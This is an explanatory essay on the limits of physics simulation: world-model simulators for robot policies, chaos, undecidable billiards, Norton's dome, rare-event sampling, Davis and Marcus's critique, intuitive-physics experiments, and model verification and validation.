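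In 160 tests with shifted movements, training reduced the share of DreamTrue's videos in which people saw a faulty interaction from 48 to 6 percent. Before this training, the model followed the robot's movements more accurately than the four other models in the comparison, so a model can move the arm correctly and still get a cup's behavior wrong. A plausible video can also be wrong. If the gripper just touches the cup's handle, the cup might slip or hold, and both would look fine. DreamTrue's test on policies compares it with another simulator, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts success on a real robot.

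### Policies the simulator has not met

Nearly all of this evidence comes from policies that resemble the simulators' training data. The eight policies in the Veo study were versions of one model. RoboWorld was trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and RoboArena uses the same kind of robot and cameras. There are reasons to doubt that the agreement between simulated and real success will carry over to a new kind of policy.

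A model can rank policies in the wrong order if its bias differs from one policy to another. Quevedo, Liang and Yang compared their world model with a physics simulator and found that the world model scored actions like those in its training data too low and unfamiliar actions too high. Suppose a familiar policy really succeeds 60 percent of the time and an unfamiliar one 45 percent. If the model takes 10 points from the first and adds 15 to the second, it rates the worse policy higher, at 60 percent to 50. In their tests the model still ranked the policies correctly, but it might not when two policies have similar success rates.

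*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a new controller. Searching for a high-scoring policy makes this worse, because the search favours policies that the simulator overrates. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for this reason, a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for improving them.

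Jeon and colleagues edited RoboArena's starting images to look like a mine, a spacecraft and other places where testing is hard, then ran the eight policies in simulation from those images. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and no real robot tried the tasks in a mine. The result shows that the simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery. Dust or poor light could still change the real ranking in ways the simulation didn't predict.

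A designer can test for this problem by excluding one kind of policy from the training data and any tuning, then checking how well the simulator predicts that policy's real results. The excluded policy should differ from the rest about as much as the new policy will.

Designers can also use a few real trials of the new policy to correct its simulated success rate. Suppose the policy succeeds in 62 percent of 1,000 simulated attempts. The designer then runs another 100 attempts both in simulation and on the real robot, using the same starting positions, and the policy succeeds in 60 of them in simulation and 45 in reality. Subtracting this 15-point difference from 62 percent gives a corrected rate of 47 percent.

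The simulation adds more to those 100 real trials when it predicts individual attempts more accurately. If the simulated and real outcomes differed in 25 of the 100 attempts, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The real trials alone would be just as precise, so the 1,000 simulated attempts add nothing. If the outcomes differed in only 15 attempts, the standard error falls to about 4 points. Reaching that precision without the simulation would take around 60 more real trials.

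## Outcomes that Newtonian mechanics leaves unpredictable

A physics engine's prediction can be wrong or impossible to obtain even if its laws are exactly right. Tiny errors in the starting state can grow until they change the outcome, which physicists call chaos. For some machines, no general procedure can determine what eventually happens, even if the starting state is known perfectly. In a few idealized cases, Newton's laws allow more than one future. Chaos often affects real designs, while the other two limits hardly ever do.

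### Errors that grow with every bounce

Suppose a ball bounces among fixed round posts of radius *r*, with gaps of about *L* between them. If its direction is off by a small angle *e*, in radians, it hits the next post about *Le* to one side of the expected point. The post's surface there is angled about *Le*/*r* differently than at the expected point, and the reflection doubles this difference. Each bounce multiplies the error by roughly 2*L*/*r*, and by more if the ball hits the post at a glancing angle.

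If the gaps between posts are ten times the radius, an error in the ball's direction grows 20-fold per bounce. With an initial error of 10⁻¹² radians, a shot aimed at the Moon would miss by less than half a millimetre. After nine bounces, the error has grown to about 29 degrees, and the simulation can't predict which post the ball will hit next. Measuring the starting direction a million times more accurately would extend the prediction by fewer than five bounces, because 20⁵ is more than 3 million. Even if the start is exact, rounding errors on a computer that stores 16 digits ruin the prediction after about 12 bounces, and time-step errors shorten this further.

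Measurement cannot improve forever, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty in position and speed. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how quickly collisions amplify that uncertainty. For billiard balls that all move and travel about a metre between collisions, nobody could know which ball will be hit next after 8 collisions. For bumper cars, which are large compared with the gaps between them, this takes 25 collisions.

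A catapult shot becomes hard to predict only when the ball hits the rim of the bin. If a tennis ball hits a rounded rim 1 centimetre thick, an error of 1 millimetre in the point of contact changes the rebound by about 3 degrees. If the ball then crosses the half-metre bin and hits the opposite rim, its position is off by about 2.6 centimetres and its second rebound by roughly 80 degrees. A single rollout can show that a ball will land in the middle of the bin, but not what will happen to a ball that bounces between the rims.

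### Dice

Dice fall between these cases. Marcin Kapitaniak and colleagues modelled a die throw in three dimensions, including air resistance and friction with the table, and compared the model with films shot at 1,500 frames per second. According to Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012), the die's initial position mattered most and air resistance had little effect. A die often kept the same face up after a bounce. *Windows of predictability in dice motion* (Dimitriadis, 2013) notes that the study found a die is slightly more likely to land on the face that was lowest at the start.

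A die loses energy at each bounce and soon stops, so an error in its starting conditions can grow only a limited number of times. A small enough error therefore leaves the result unchanged. *Randomness of the tossed coin* (Kapitaniak, 2012) reports that a toss becomes impossible to predict, however accurately its starting conditions are known, only in the limit of infinitely many bounces, and that dice behave similarly. But Marcin Kapitaniak said in *Predicting a die throw* (2012), a news release from the American Institute of Physics, that predicting an ordinary throw requires such high accuracy that the result is random for practical purposes. A die that lands on a soft surface is easier to predict.

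### A particle that imitates a computer

Better measurement makes chaotic systems slightly easier to predict, but it doesn't help with undecidability, where no general procedure can answer every question of a certain kind.

The standard example concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

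*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can imitate any Turing machine. The particle's position stores the tape. For example, a position 0.1011 metres from a wall could represent a tape that reads 1, 0, 1, 1. A pair of curved mirrors that multiplies this distance by 10 moves every digit one place to the left, which has the same effect as moving the tape. Particles whose first digit is 0 arrive in a different place from those whose first digit is 1, so separate mirrors can handle them. A sideways shift of 0.1 metres changes the first digit from 0 to 1. Moore's actual design uses two coordinates, one for each half of the tape, and needs only a finite number of mirrors.

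The particle enters a particular region when the Turing machine it imitates stops. No procedure can always determine whether the particle ever gets there, because such a procedure could also determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which is impossible. This holds even if we know the starting position exactly. We can run the simulation and wait, but a particle that hasn't arrived after a million bounces might still arrive later.

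Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, but Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier designs had used many balls, three-dimensional walls or moving walls. If the simulated machine stops, the ball hits a wall at a right angle and goes back the way it came, so it repeats the same path forever. If the machine never stops, the path never repeats. Therefore, no general procedure can determine whether a ball's path on this table will repeat, or whether the ball will reach a given area.

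### Does the machine need unlimited precision?

Both constructions store an endless tape in the digits of a position, so each extra symbol requires finer walls. Miranda and Ramos's table needs infinitely many small wall segments. If the strip that stores the tape is a metre wide, a machine only six symbols from its starting point uses segments about 0.3 nanometres long, roughly the size of an atom.

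The need for infinite precision is a strong objection to applying the results to real objects. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) explains that the usual ways of imitating a Turing machine in a limited space fail without it. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) measured how much information a noisy system can carry from one step to the next in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*. If random noise shifts a position by about a millionth of the available range, the position can carry only about 20 bits, far short of a Turing machine's endless tape.

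People who check designs by computer had long suspected that undecidability never arises in real systems, because their programs usually finished. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, give a precise version of this idea. They call a system robust if sufficiently small disturbances at every step don't change which places it can reach. For a robust system in a limited space, two searches together always give an answer:

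```
repeat, with a smaller disturbance d each time:
    run the exact simulation a little longer
        if it reaches the region, answer "yes"
    divide the space into cells fine enough for d
    check every path through the cells that d allows
        if none reaches the region, answer "no"
```

The second search can finish because there are only finitely many cells, but it may take far too long. Blanc (2026) proved in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that some robust systems are as hard to check as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that problems this hard have no fast general solution.

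Researchers disagree about how much the idealized results matter. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute says they are profound but have no implications for humans. Others reply that science relies on idealizations that involve infinity, such as treating the ocean as a continuous fluid.

Setting a deadline usually makes it possible to judge a candidate. There may be no general method for finding out whether a ball ever reaches a bin, but a 10-second rollout can show whether it gets there within 10 seconds, provided the starting data are accurate enough. Candidates that contain a computer are harder to judge. An engineer can't check every state of a robot's memory to find out whether its control program will ever get stuck, because the number of states, though finite, is too large.

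### Norton's dome

A rollout gives one future for each starting state, but Newton's laws sometimes allow several. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a frictionless dome with a point-sized mass at rest exactly on top. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

*h* = 2*r*^(3/2)/(3*g*).

Its slope there makes gravity accelerate the mass outwards at a rate of √*r*, in metres and seconds. At the top, *r* is zero and so is the acceleration, so the mass can stay there forever. But it can also sit still until any time *T* and then slide off in any direction, with

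*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144.

The speed is (*t* − *T*)³/36, so the acceleration is (*t* − *T*)²/12, which equals √*r*, as required. The mass moves 7 millimetres in the first second after *T* and 4.3 metres in the first five, although nothing pushed it.

Newton's laws allow the reverse of any frictionless motion. A mass that slides up the dome at just the right speed comes to rest at the top after a finite time, so a mass at rest there can also start sliding down without a push. On an ordinary rounded hill, a mass with just enough speed to reach the top would take forever to get there, so the reverse motion can never begin.

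The laws also give no probability that the mass will leave within a given time, so a Monte Carlo test has no probability distribution to sample from. A physics engine that starts the mass exactly at the top would calculate zero force at every step and leave it there, without indicating that other solutions exist.

Critics usually reply that the dome is unphysical, because its curvature is infinite at the top and a real surface would bend under the weight and lose the necessary shape. Norton agrees that nobody could build it, since quantum mechanics rules out placing a mass exactly at rest at an exact point. But his claim is about what Newton's theory permits, and textbooks use equally extreme idealizations, such as a table with a perfectly sharp edge.

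Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replaced the point particle with a solid ball and proved that the ball, however small, stays at the top if it starts exactly at rest there. The ball's centre follows a smoother curve than the surface, and near the top this curve is shaped like an ordinary hill. Their proof covers some other shapes too, but not necessarily a body that touches the dome with a sharp tip.

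A real ball would still not stay there. By their equations, a frictionless ball the size of a tennis ball that starts a billionth of a metre off centre slides a centimetre within two seconds. An engineer should reject a plan or design that depends on such a balance because the balance is unstable, not because Newton's laws allow two outcomes. The three perfectly stacked spheres that seven physics engines simulated incorrectly were a similar case.

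### Averages

Many goals don't depend on any single object's path. A machine that scatters seed over a field has to spread it evenly, but where a particular seed lands doesn't matter. A simulator can get every path wrong after a few bounces and still predict the overall pattern, if its physical laws and distribution of starting states are right.

A simulation that assumes dice are perfect cubes can predict the average of many rolls closely, but not always exactly. In 1894 the biologist Raphael Weldon reported 26,306 rolls of 12 dice. Dimitriadis reports that fives and sixes came up 33.77 percent of the time instead of the expected 33.33. The difference is small, but about five times what chance would typically produce over so many rolls. When a researcher repeated the experiment with an automated set-up in 2009, the results were close to those of fair dice. The simulation would have predicted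 both averages well enough for a board game, but not for a casino that might lose money on Weldon's dice.

Noise can make long-run averages easier to predict. Moore showed that these averages can be impossible to compute for the particle without noise. Braverman and colleagues proved that adding even a small amount of a standard kind of random noise makes the long-run statistics computable in a limited space.

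### Correcting errors as they arise

A device that measures its own errors can remove them before they grow. For example, the tilt of a metre-long broom balanced on its end doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so an error of a tenth of a degree brings it down in about two seconds. Suppose a robot measures the tilt 50 times a second and moves the base to correct it. Between measurements the tilt grows by about 8 percent. If each correction removes half of it, and inaccurate measurements add up to 0.1 degrees each time, then roughly

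new tilt ≤ 0.54 × old tilt + 0.1 degrees.

The broom's tilt settles below about 0.22 degrees and stays there as long as the robot keeps working. Nobody can predict the broom's exact movements over the next hour, but a simulation can show that it stays up.

Feedback works only if each correction removes more error than has built up since the last one. If the robot measured its tilt once a second, the tilt would grow 46-fold between measurements, and each correction would have to remove about 98 percent of it. Badly tuned feedback can also make errors grow, as it probably did for the robot submarine that took different paths in three simulators. If a ball is already in flight, a bin on wheels could correct for the error by moving to catch it.

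### Designs that tolerate small errors

A designer can also avoid designs that are sensitive to small errors. Suppose one catapult throws the ball straight into the bin, and another bounces it off two posts first, with the gaps and posts described earlier. A simulation with exact starting data might show the bouncing ball landing in the centre and the direct throw landing 10 centimetres to one side. The direct throw is still the better design, because an error of a tenth of a degree in the launch direction moves it less than 2 centimetres sideways over 10 metres, but makes the other ball leave the second post about 40 degrees off course.

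A planner that ranks candidates by a single exact rollout may well choose a trick shot. The simulated result is correct for that exact start, but a slightly different start could make the shot fail. A Monte Carlo test reveals this sensitivity if its random changes are at least as large as the errors expected in the real device. The planner can then rank candidates by their success rate or by their worst result. If moving the start by a millimetre moves the result by a metre, measuring more carefully will rarely make the design reliable.

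A small change to the design often helps more than a better simulation. Sand in the bottom of the bin stops the ball on first contact, and a funnel above the bin guides balls on many different paths to the same place. The dice study supports this, because dice bounce less on a soft or smooth table. Someone who wants an unpredictable result can instead throw the dice on a hard, high-friction table.

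## Problems for which simulation is a poor way to reason

In 2016, Davis and Marcus argued that simulation can't be the only way to reason about physical things, however accurate it becomes. For example, people can tell without a simulation that an eel in a closed fish tank will still be there in an hour. Simulation works well, they wrote, when the starting state is completely specified, a good theory of the situation exists, the range of sizes and times is moderate, and the question asks for a prediction. Many practical problems fail at least one of these conditions, so solving them also requires other methods.

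They list twelve challenges for simulation. Nine of them fit under the four conditions.

| Condition | Challenges when it fails |
|---|---|
| Complete starting state | Missing information, irrelevant information, outcomes that depend on tiny differences |
| Good theory | Finding a model, choosing what to simplify, noticing nonsensical results |
| Moderate range of scales | Extreme distances and times, dividing time into steps |
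| Question about prediction | Planning, design, working out causes |

The other three challenges arise even when all four conditions hold, because simulation does unnecessary work. A simple rule may give the answer, as with the objects in the shaken box. Knowledge from outside physics may give a better answer, as with the baseball pitcher's accuracy. And a simulator may keep recalculating things that don't change. If someone drops a block on one of two separate towers, a simple engine works out at every step that the forces in the other tower still balance. Game engines often avoid this by putting objects at rest to "sleep", which at least partly solves this last challenge.

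Davis and Marcus concede that they can't estimate what share of physical reasoning simulation could handle. Their examples show that simulation has limits, but not how often an engineer will run into them.

### The eel and the suitcase

To simulate the eel, a program would need a model of how eels swim, and then many different swims. Someone who doesn't know how eels swim would have to invent swimming mechanisms at random.

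In another of their examples, a traveller locks a shirt in a suitcase and checks it onto a flight to Chicago. The suitcase gets lost and turns up in Dallas three days later, battered but still locked. Nobody knows what happened to it in between, so its journey can't be simulated, but the shirt is certainly still inside.

The rule that things in a closed container stay there is enough for both cases, as long as they can't pass through the walls or break them. Applying it requires knowing that the container is closed and strong enough, but not the mass or position of anything inside. These conditions matter because water soaks through a paper bag and a gorilla can break out of a balsa-wood cage. The rule doesn't show where in the tank the eel is, so it wouldn't help someone trying to net the eel in one corner.

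Even a crude simulation adds nothing when the eel is in a closed tank. A program could treat the eel as a point that moves at random and turns back at the glass. Every rollout would end with the eel in the tank, because the programmer had already assumed that it can't pass through the glass. Rollouts would add something if the lid had a small hole, because the question would then be how soon the eel is likely to find it.

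Other rules extend a known result to a new case. If a toy fits in one box, it fits in any box at least as long, wide and high. If a catapult's throw clears a 3-metre wall, the same throw clears a 2-metre wall in the same place, so there is no need to run the model again.

### The tool on the scaffold

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to deal with missing information. Davis and Marcus accept that it often works, but point out that it can miss unlikely but important events. They imagine a person standing below a scaffold on which a tool is precariously balanced. The person simulates several ways the tool might fall, finds that it misses them every time, and wrongly concludes that they are safe.

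If the tool would hit the person in a fraction *p* of falls, the chance that *N* independent rollouts all miss is (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, a hundred rollouts all miss 90 percent of the time, and a thousand all miss 37 percent of the time. This chance is roughly e^(−*pN*), which drops to 5 percent when *pN* is 3, so *N* rollouts without a failure are good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Measuring a small failure rate takes many more rollouts. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10 percent requires around 100 simulated failures, and therefore around 100 million rollouts.

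Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose that a catapult breaks a window only when the launch speed is at least 5 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve happens once in 3.5 million throws. Ten thousand ordinary rollouts would almost certainly include no such throw. If the designer instead draws speeds from a bell curve centred 5 standard deviations above the average, half the throws break the window. Each of these then counts with the weight

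e^(12.5 − 5*x*),

where *x* is the speed in standard deviations above the true average. This is the ratio between how often that speed really occurs and how often the designer drew it. A throw at exactly 5 standard deviations counts as about 4 millionths of a failure. Averaging the weights over all 10,000 rollouts, with 0 for every miss, gives the true rate with a typical error of about 2.4 percent of its value.

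The designer has to know beforehand that fast throws are the dangerous ones. The cross-entropy method can discover which throws are dangerous automatically, but it too can miss a kind of failure if none of its early samples come near it. The bell curve also has to be accurate far from the average, where there are hardly any measurements. A rare fault in the elastic band could make very fast throws a thousand times more common than the curve implies.

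Davis and Marcus have a related objection to the probabilities themselves. A bell curve fitted to 500 measured throws describes how the throws vary by chance. If a bell curve is used for how firmly a stranger left a tool on a scaffold, it represents only our ignorance, and there may be no good reason to choose it over another curve.

A rule works better for the person under the scaffold. A tool that slides off a 10-metre scaffold at no more than 2 metres per second falls for 1.4 seconds and lands within 3 metres of the edge, unless it hits something on the way. Anyone within that distance should move. This calculation doesn't give the probability of an accident, but the probability hardly matters when stepping aside takes almost no effort. If the only precaution were to close a busy street for a month, the probability would matter, and the millions of rollouts might be worthwhile.

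### The nut and the bolt

Sampling also has trouble with facts that random cases rarely satisfy. For example, someone may want to know how many turns will remove a nut from a bolt whose threads are hidden. The answer is almost certainly more than half a turn and fewer than 50. To find this by Monte Carlo simulation, a program would generate random nuts and bolts, keep the few pairs that fit, and simulate unscrewing them.

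Hardly any random pairs would fit, even if only two measurements mattered. If diameters ranged from 3 to 20 millimetres and had to agree to within 0.1 millimetres, and thread spacings ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 millimetres and had to agree to within 0.02, only about one pair in 4,000 would pass. A program that generated complete random shapes would almost never find a match. Irrelevant details make matches even rarer. If the bolt has a seven-sided head with the maker's monogram on it, a program that requires every recorded detail to match will reject nearly every bolt as well.

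To get a matching pair, a programmer can write a generator that makes a bolt first and then a nut to fit it. Davis and Marcus argue that this uses the programmer's knowledge of how nuts fit bolts, and that a program writing its own generator would need the same knowledge before it could simulate anything. A program with that knowledge would hardly need the simulation. Each turn moves the nut by one thread, so a nut that has to travel 20 millimetres on threads 1.25 millimetres apart comes off after 16 turns.

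### Scissors and starlight

The second condition, a good theory, is not always met for ordinary objects. Most people know that scissors won't cut firewood, but Davis and Marcus expect good models of everyday cutting to be hard to find in the engineering literature. This objection is weaker than it was in 2016, because a world model can learn from video how materials behave. But it needs relevant recordings, and there are few videos of people trying to cut firewood with scissors.

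Their example of the third condition is that closing one's eyes hides the North Star. Simulating this directly would mean following particles of light from the star in random directions until some reached the eye, and only about one in 10⁴² would. Following a single particle for 433 light-years, in steps short enough to detect an eyelid a millimetre thick, would take about 4 × 10²¹ steps. The answer follows immediately from the rule that light travels in straight lines and doesn't pass through eyelids.

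### The terrarium and the search for plans

A design problem has no starting state to simulate until somebody has proposed a design. Davis and Marcus imagine someone who wants to keep a pet toad in a terrarium on a windowsill. The terrarium can't be sealed, because the toad would suffocate, or open at the top, because the toad would jump out. It needs a flat bottom and has to fit on the sill, and the owner has to be able to clean it and put in food and water.

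These requirements come from general knowledge about toads and boxes, and they already suggest something like a glass box with a removable mesh lid. Simulation becomes useful after that, for example to check whether the box would tip over if the toad jumped against one side. A program could in principle discover the requirements by simulating random boxes and seeing what went wrong, but it would discover the need for air only if somebody who already knew that toads need air had included breathing in the model.

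Working out causes is also difficult for a program that can only predict. A person who sees water dripping slowly from the bottom of a bucket infers that it has a small hole. A simulator would need another program to propose buckets with different kinds of damage until one dripped the same way.

Planning has the same structure, and Davis and Marcus thought it unrealistic to sample from the vast space of possible plans. They are right about blind sampling. Ten steps with 100 options each give 10²⁰ plans, which would take about 3 million years to test at a million rollouts per second. They acknowledged one counterexample, a program that planned shots in robot soccer and miniature golf by searching through simulated actions, but noted that it had only a few kinds of action available.

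Language models and policies trained on demonstrations have since made much larger spaces manageable, because they can suggest a handful of plausible candidates for the simulator to sort. In the Besiege tests, a search that began with random machines never came close to matching Gemini's best catapult. The 2016 doubt is therefore no longer a good reason to reject planning by simulation, but it does support Davis and Marcus's wider claim, because the knowledge of what is worth trying doesn't come from the simulator. Proposing candidates can still be the weak point, as it was in most of the planning failures that Jia and colleagues found on the block-pushing task PushT.

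### Rules that choose what to simulate

Rules and simulation can be used for different parts of a problem. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a review by Smith, Hamrick and other supporters of the idea that people simulate, describes a model of how people stack blocks into a given shape. The model first searches for symbolic plans that specify which blocks to move, in what order, and with one hand or two. It then scores each plan by whether the tower would be stable after every step. Rules can also be used to check a simulation afterwards. For example, the rule that a pendulum doesn't swing higher unless something pushes it would have exposed the error in the explicit Euler method.

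Simulating a problem can lead people to a rule that makes further simulation unnecessary. When people judge which way the last gear in a chain will turn, they take longer the more gears there are, as if they were turning each one in their heads. Then some of them notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. After that, they only have to count the gears to know, for example, that the first and the hundred-and-first turn the same way.

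Another reply to Davis and Marcus is that a simulation can be partial, leaving out whatever doesn't matter. For example, a simulation of someone pouring lemonade at a fair can omit the Ferris wheel. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, object that a model with enough unspecified parts is hard to distinguish from reasoning in formal logic. That is mostly a dispute about names, which needn't concern an engineer. A more serious difficulty is that a program must decide what to leave out without simulating it first.

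### Will the tower fall?

People solve problems like these every day, often with little information, so psychologists have tested whether people use simulation to do it. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013) that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that runs a few rough simulations from slightly different starting states.

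In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall, seeing every tower six times. The researchers then ran an ordinary physics engine on many copies of each tower, with the blocks shifted at random by about a fifth of their shorter side and a slight push added. The average share of blocks that fell had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with only 0.64 for a single exact simulation of each tower.

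People answered correctly only 66 percent of the time, and the random shifts help explain their mistakes. One tower stood in the exact simulation but was so delicately balanced that almost any shifted copy fell, and people rated it among the least stable.

Battaglia and colleagues kept the model's settings the same for later experiments and changed only what each new task required. When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 percent of towers. In another task, people judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off a table if something bumped it. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's, which dropped to 0.68 when the model ignored obstacles fixed to the table. In every experiment, formulas based on visible features, such as a tower's height, predicted people's answers less well than the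 model did.

The variation in people's answers suggested that each judgment came from only three to seven simulations. Smith and colleagues report an average of two to four in a task about whether a ball would go through a hole, and people took longer over close cases. A probability estimated from five simulations is typically off by around 20 percentage points, which is good enough for deciding whether to steady a pile of dishes. But a danger with a 1 percent chance would appear in none of the five 95 percent of the time, so a person under a scaffold who relied on mental simulation would probably feel safe.

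### The virtual tools game

Using a tool requires thinking of actions to try, unlike judging whether a tower will fall. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) built a computer game in which a player has to get a red object into a green area. The player places one of three oddly shaped tools somewhere in the scene, watches what happens, and can try again. Each of 94 people played 14 of the game's 20 levels. On average, they solved 81 percent of the levels they played and made 4.5 attempts at each, but only 31 percent of players solved the hardest level.

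The researchers compared the players with a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update", which works roughly like this:

```
repeat until the level is solved or time runs out:
    propose a tool and a position, at first above or below a movable object
    run 4 simulations with random errors in the collisions
    score ← how much closer the red object gets than with no tool
    make positions like the high-scoring ones more likely in later proposals
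    if the score is high enough, or after 5 proposals without acting:
        try the best placement in the real game and learn from the result
```

The model needed 4.2 attempts on average. Levels that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. Removing the starting proposals, the simulations or the updating made the model match the players less closely. On ten new levels with 50 new players, the correlation rose to 0.95 without any adjustment, although removing the updating no longer made a clear difference.

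Allen and colleagues also tested a neural network that proposed solutions without simulating. It was trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels, but solved the test levels at a rate barely above chance. In this comparison, training on similar levels did not make up for the lack of simulation, though a result from a 2019 network is little evidence of what current ones could do.

Two extra levels show what the model lacks. In one, a tool fits exactly into a hole, which many people notice at once. The model can find this fit only by simulating a placement there, and it succeeded only 10 percent of the time. In the other, an unreliable catapult has to throw something over a barrier to hit a ball. Most throws fail, so the model usually ends up knocking a different ball a little nearer to the goal, and it solved the level 8 percent of the time. Someone working backwards from the goal would first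 look for any throw that clears the barrier, then adjust it to hit the ball.

### Mistakes that a simulator wouldn't make

In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) looked for mistakes that people shouldn't make if they simulate. Any simulator has to keep track of every block in a tower, because each one affects the others. The researchers showed 100 people a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and asked which picture showed the result. The three wrong pictures showed something impossible, such as a missing block or a block of a different colour. People chose correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They did best, at 69 percent, when the wrong pictures were missing three blocks, and no better than guessing when the wrong pictures had one extra block.

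A simulator also moves all objects forward in time together, so it should get the order of events right. In the second experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of scenes in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate sets of ramps. They predicted which ball would reach the ground first and were right in an average of 4.8 of 12 scenes, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers had designed the scenes to mislead, so the result does not show that such errors are common.

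In the third experiment, sixty people watched a pink sphere begin to fall near a hole in the ground while a cannonball flew towards it. They estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. They separately estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second estimate was 7.3 percentage points higher on average. Someone who counted the outcomes of one set of simulations could not get this result, because every run in which both things happen is also a run in which the sphere ends up on the grass.

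Partial simulation may explain the third result. If the question doesn't mention the cannonball, people may leave it out of their simulation. Suppose that without the cannonball the sphere misses the hole in 2 of 10 imagined runs, and that with it the cannonball knocks the sphere onto the grass in 5 of 10. The person would answer 20 percent to the question that doesn't mention the cannonball and 50 percent to the one that does. Bass et al. (2022) built a model on this idea and found that it closely matched people's answers in an extended set of such scenes. The idea also fits a finding that surprised Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, which was that people who said they had visualised the scene made larger errors of this kind than the others.

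The result with the collapsed towers is harder to explain this way. People might simulate all ten blocks without being able to recall each one afterwards, but then it's strange that they can use the blocks to judge whether the tower falls, yet fail to notice that there is one too many.

### When do people simulate?

People seem to switch between simulation and other ways of reasoning. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation matched their answers in most cases. But when the layout forced the ball to pass one target before reaching the other, people knew the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted. They had probably noticed that every possible path led to the same target first.

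How people reason about a problem can also depend on how the question is asked. If a swinging pendulum's string is cut, people are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the weight, but very bad at drawing the path it will take. Smith and colleagues suggest that drawings and explanations rely on a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning, so errors in them aren't evidence against the theory that people have an intuitive physics engine. Davis and colleagues reply that the theory makes no general predictions until somebody can specify in advance which problems people will simulate. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, researchers have reached no strong consensus on whether people simulate or use simpler rules based on what they see.

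## What a passed simulation justifies

A designer whose simulated catapult hits the bin in every throw would like to conclude that the real one will hit it too. That conclusion needs five premises besides the simulated result:

1. The model includes the physics that affects the outcome.
2. The model's inputs match the real catapult, ball and bin.
3. The goal test says what the designer means.
4. The search didn't select this candidate for the model's errors.
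5. The simulated conditions cover the conditions of use.

Real throws that were not used to build the model can support the first premise. They should differ from the earlier throws about as much as the new catapult does. To support the second premise, the designer measures the actual band and ball instead of copying typical values, and varies each input in the model to see which ones matter. With the smaller catapult, launch speed matters far more than angle, so the designer should measure it more carefully.

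The designer can check the goal test on outcomes people have already judged, including odd ones such as a ball that knocks the bin aside. The model has no variable for some goals, such as a patient's comfort, so people have to judge those. To support the fourth premise, the designer needs to record how many candidates the search tried and test the winner in reality or in a model with different errors.

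The fifth premise can become false after testing. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensors. On the road, the car has to keep checking whether those assumptions still hold and work out how a change such as fog affects safety.

Doubts about the premises add up. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, is only 77 percent sure that all five are true. The catapult may still work if a premise is false, because some errors are harmless or cancel out, but then the simulation doesn't justify expecting it to.

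### Verification and validation

The argument also depends on the program having solved its equations correctly. Checking this is called verification, while validation is checking whether they are the right equations for the use in question. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

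Verification doesn't require a real catapult. At a time step of 0.01 seconds, the explicit Euler method's error was 7 centimetres, so halving the step should bring the landing point 3.5 centimetres closer. If it moves by a different amount, the code probably contains a mistake. The programmer can also compare the result with the exact formula for a throw in a vacuum.

A program that leaves out air resistance can pass both checks. It is good enough for a steel ball but not for a tennis ball, so a single validation can't cover every use. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify programs with high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions.

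### Why nobody can prove a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, object to both "verification" and "validation". They were writing about models that governments use for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They argue that verifying something means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. A groundwater model isn't closed, because it needs values for the rock's properties everywhere, and geologists have measured them in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's.

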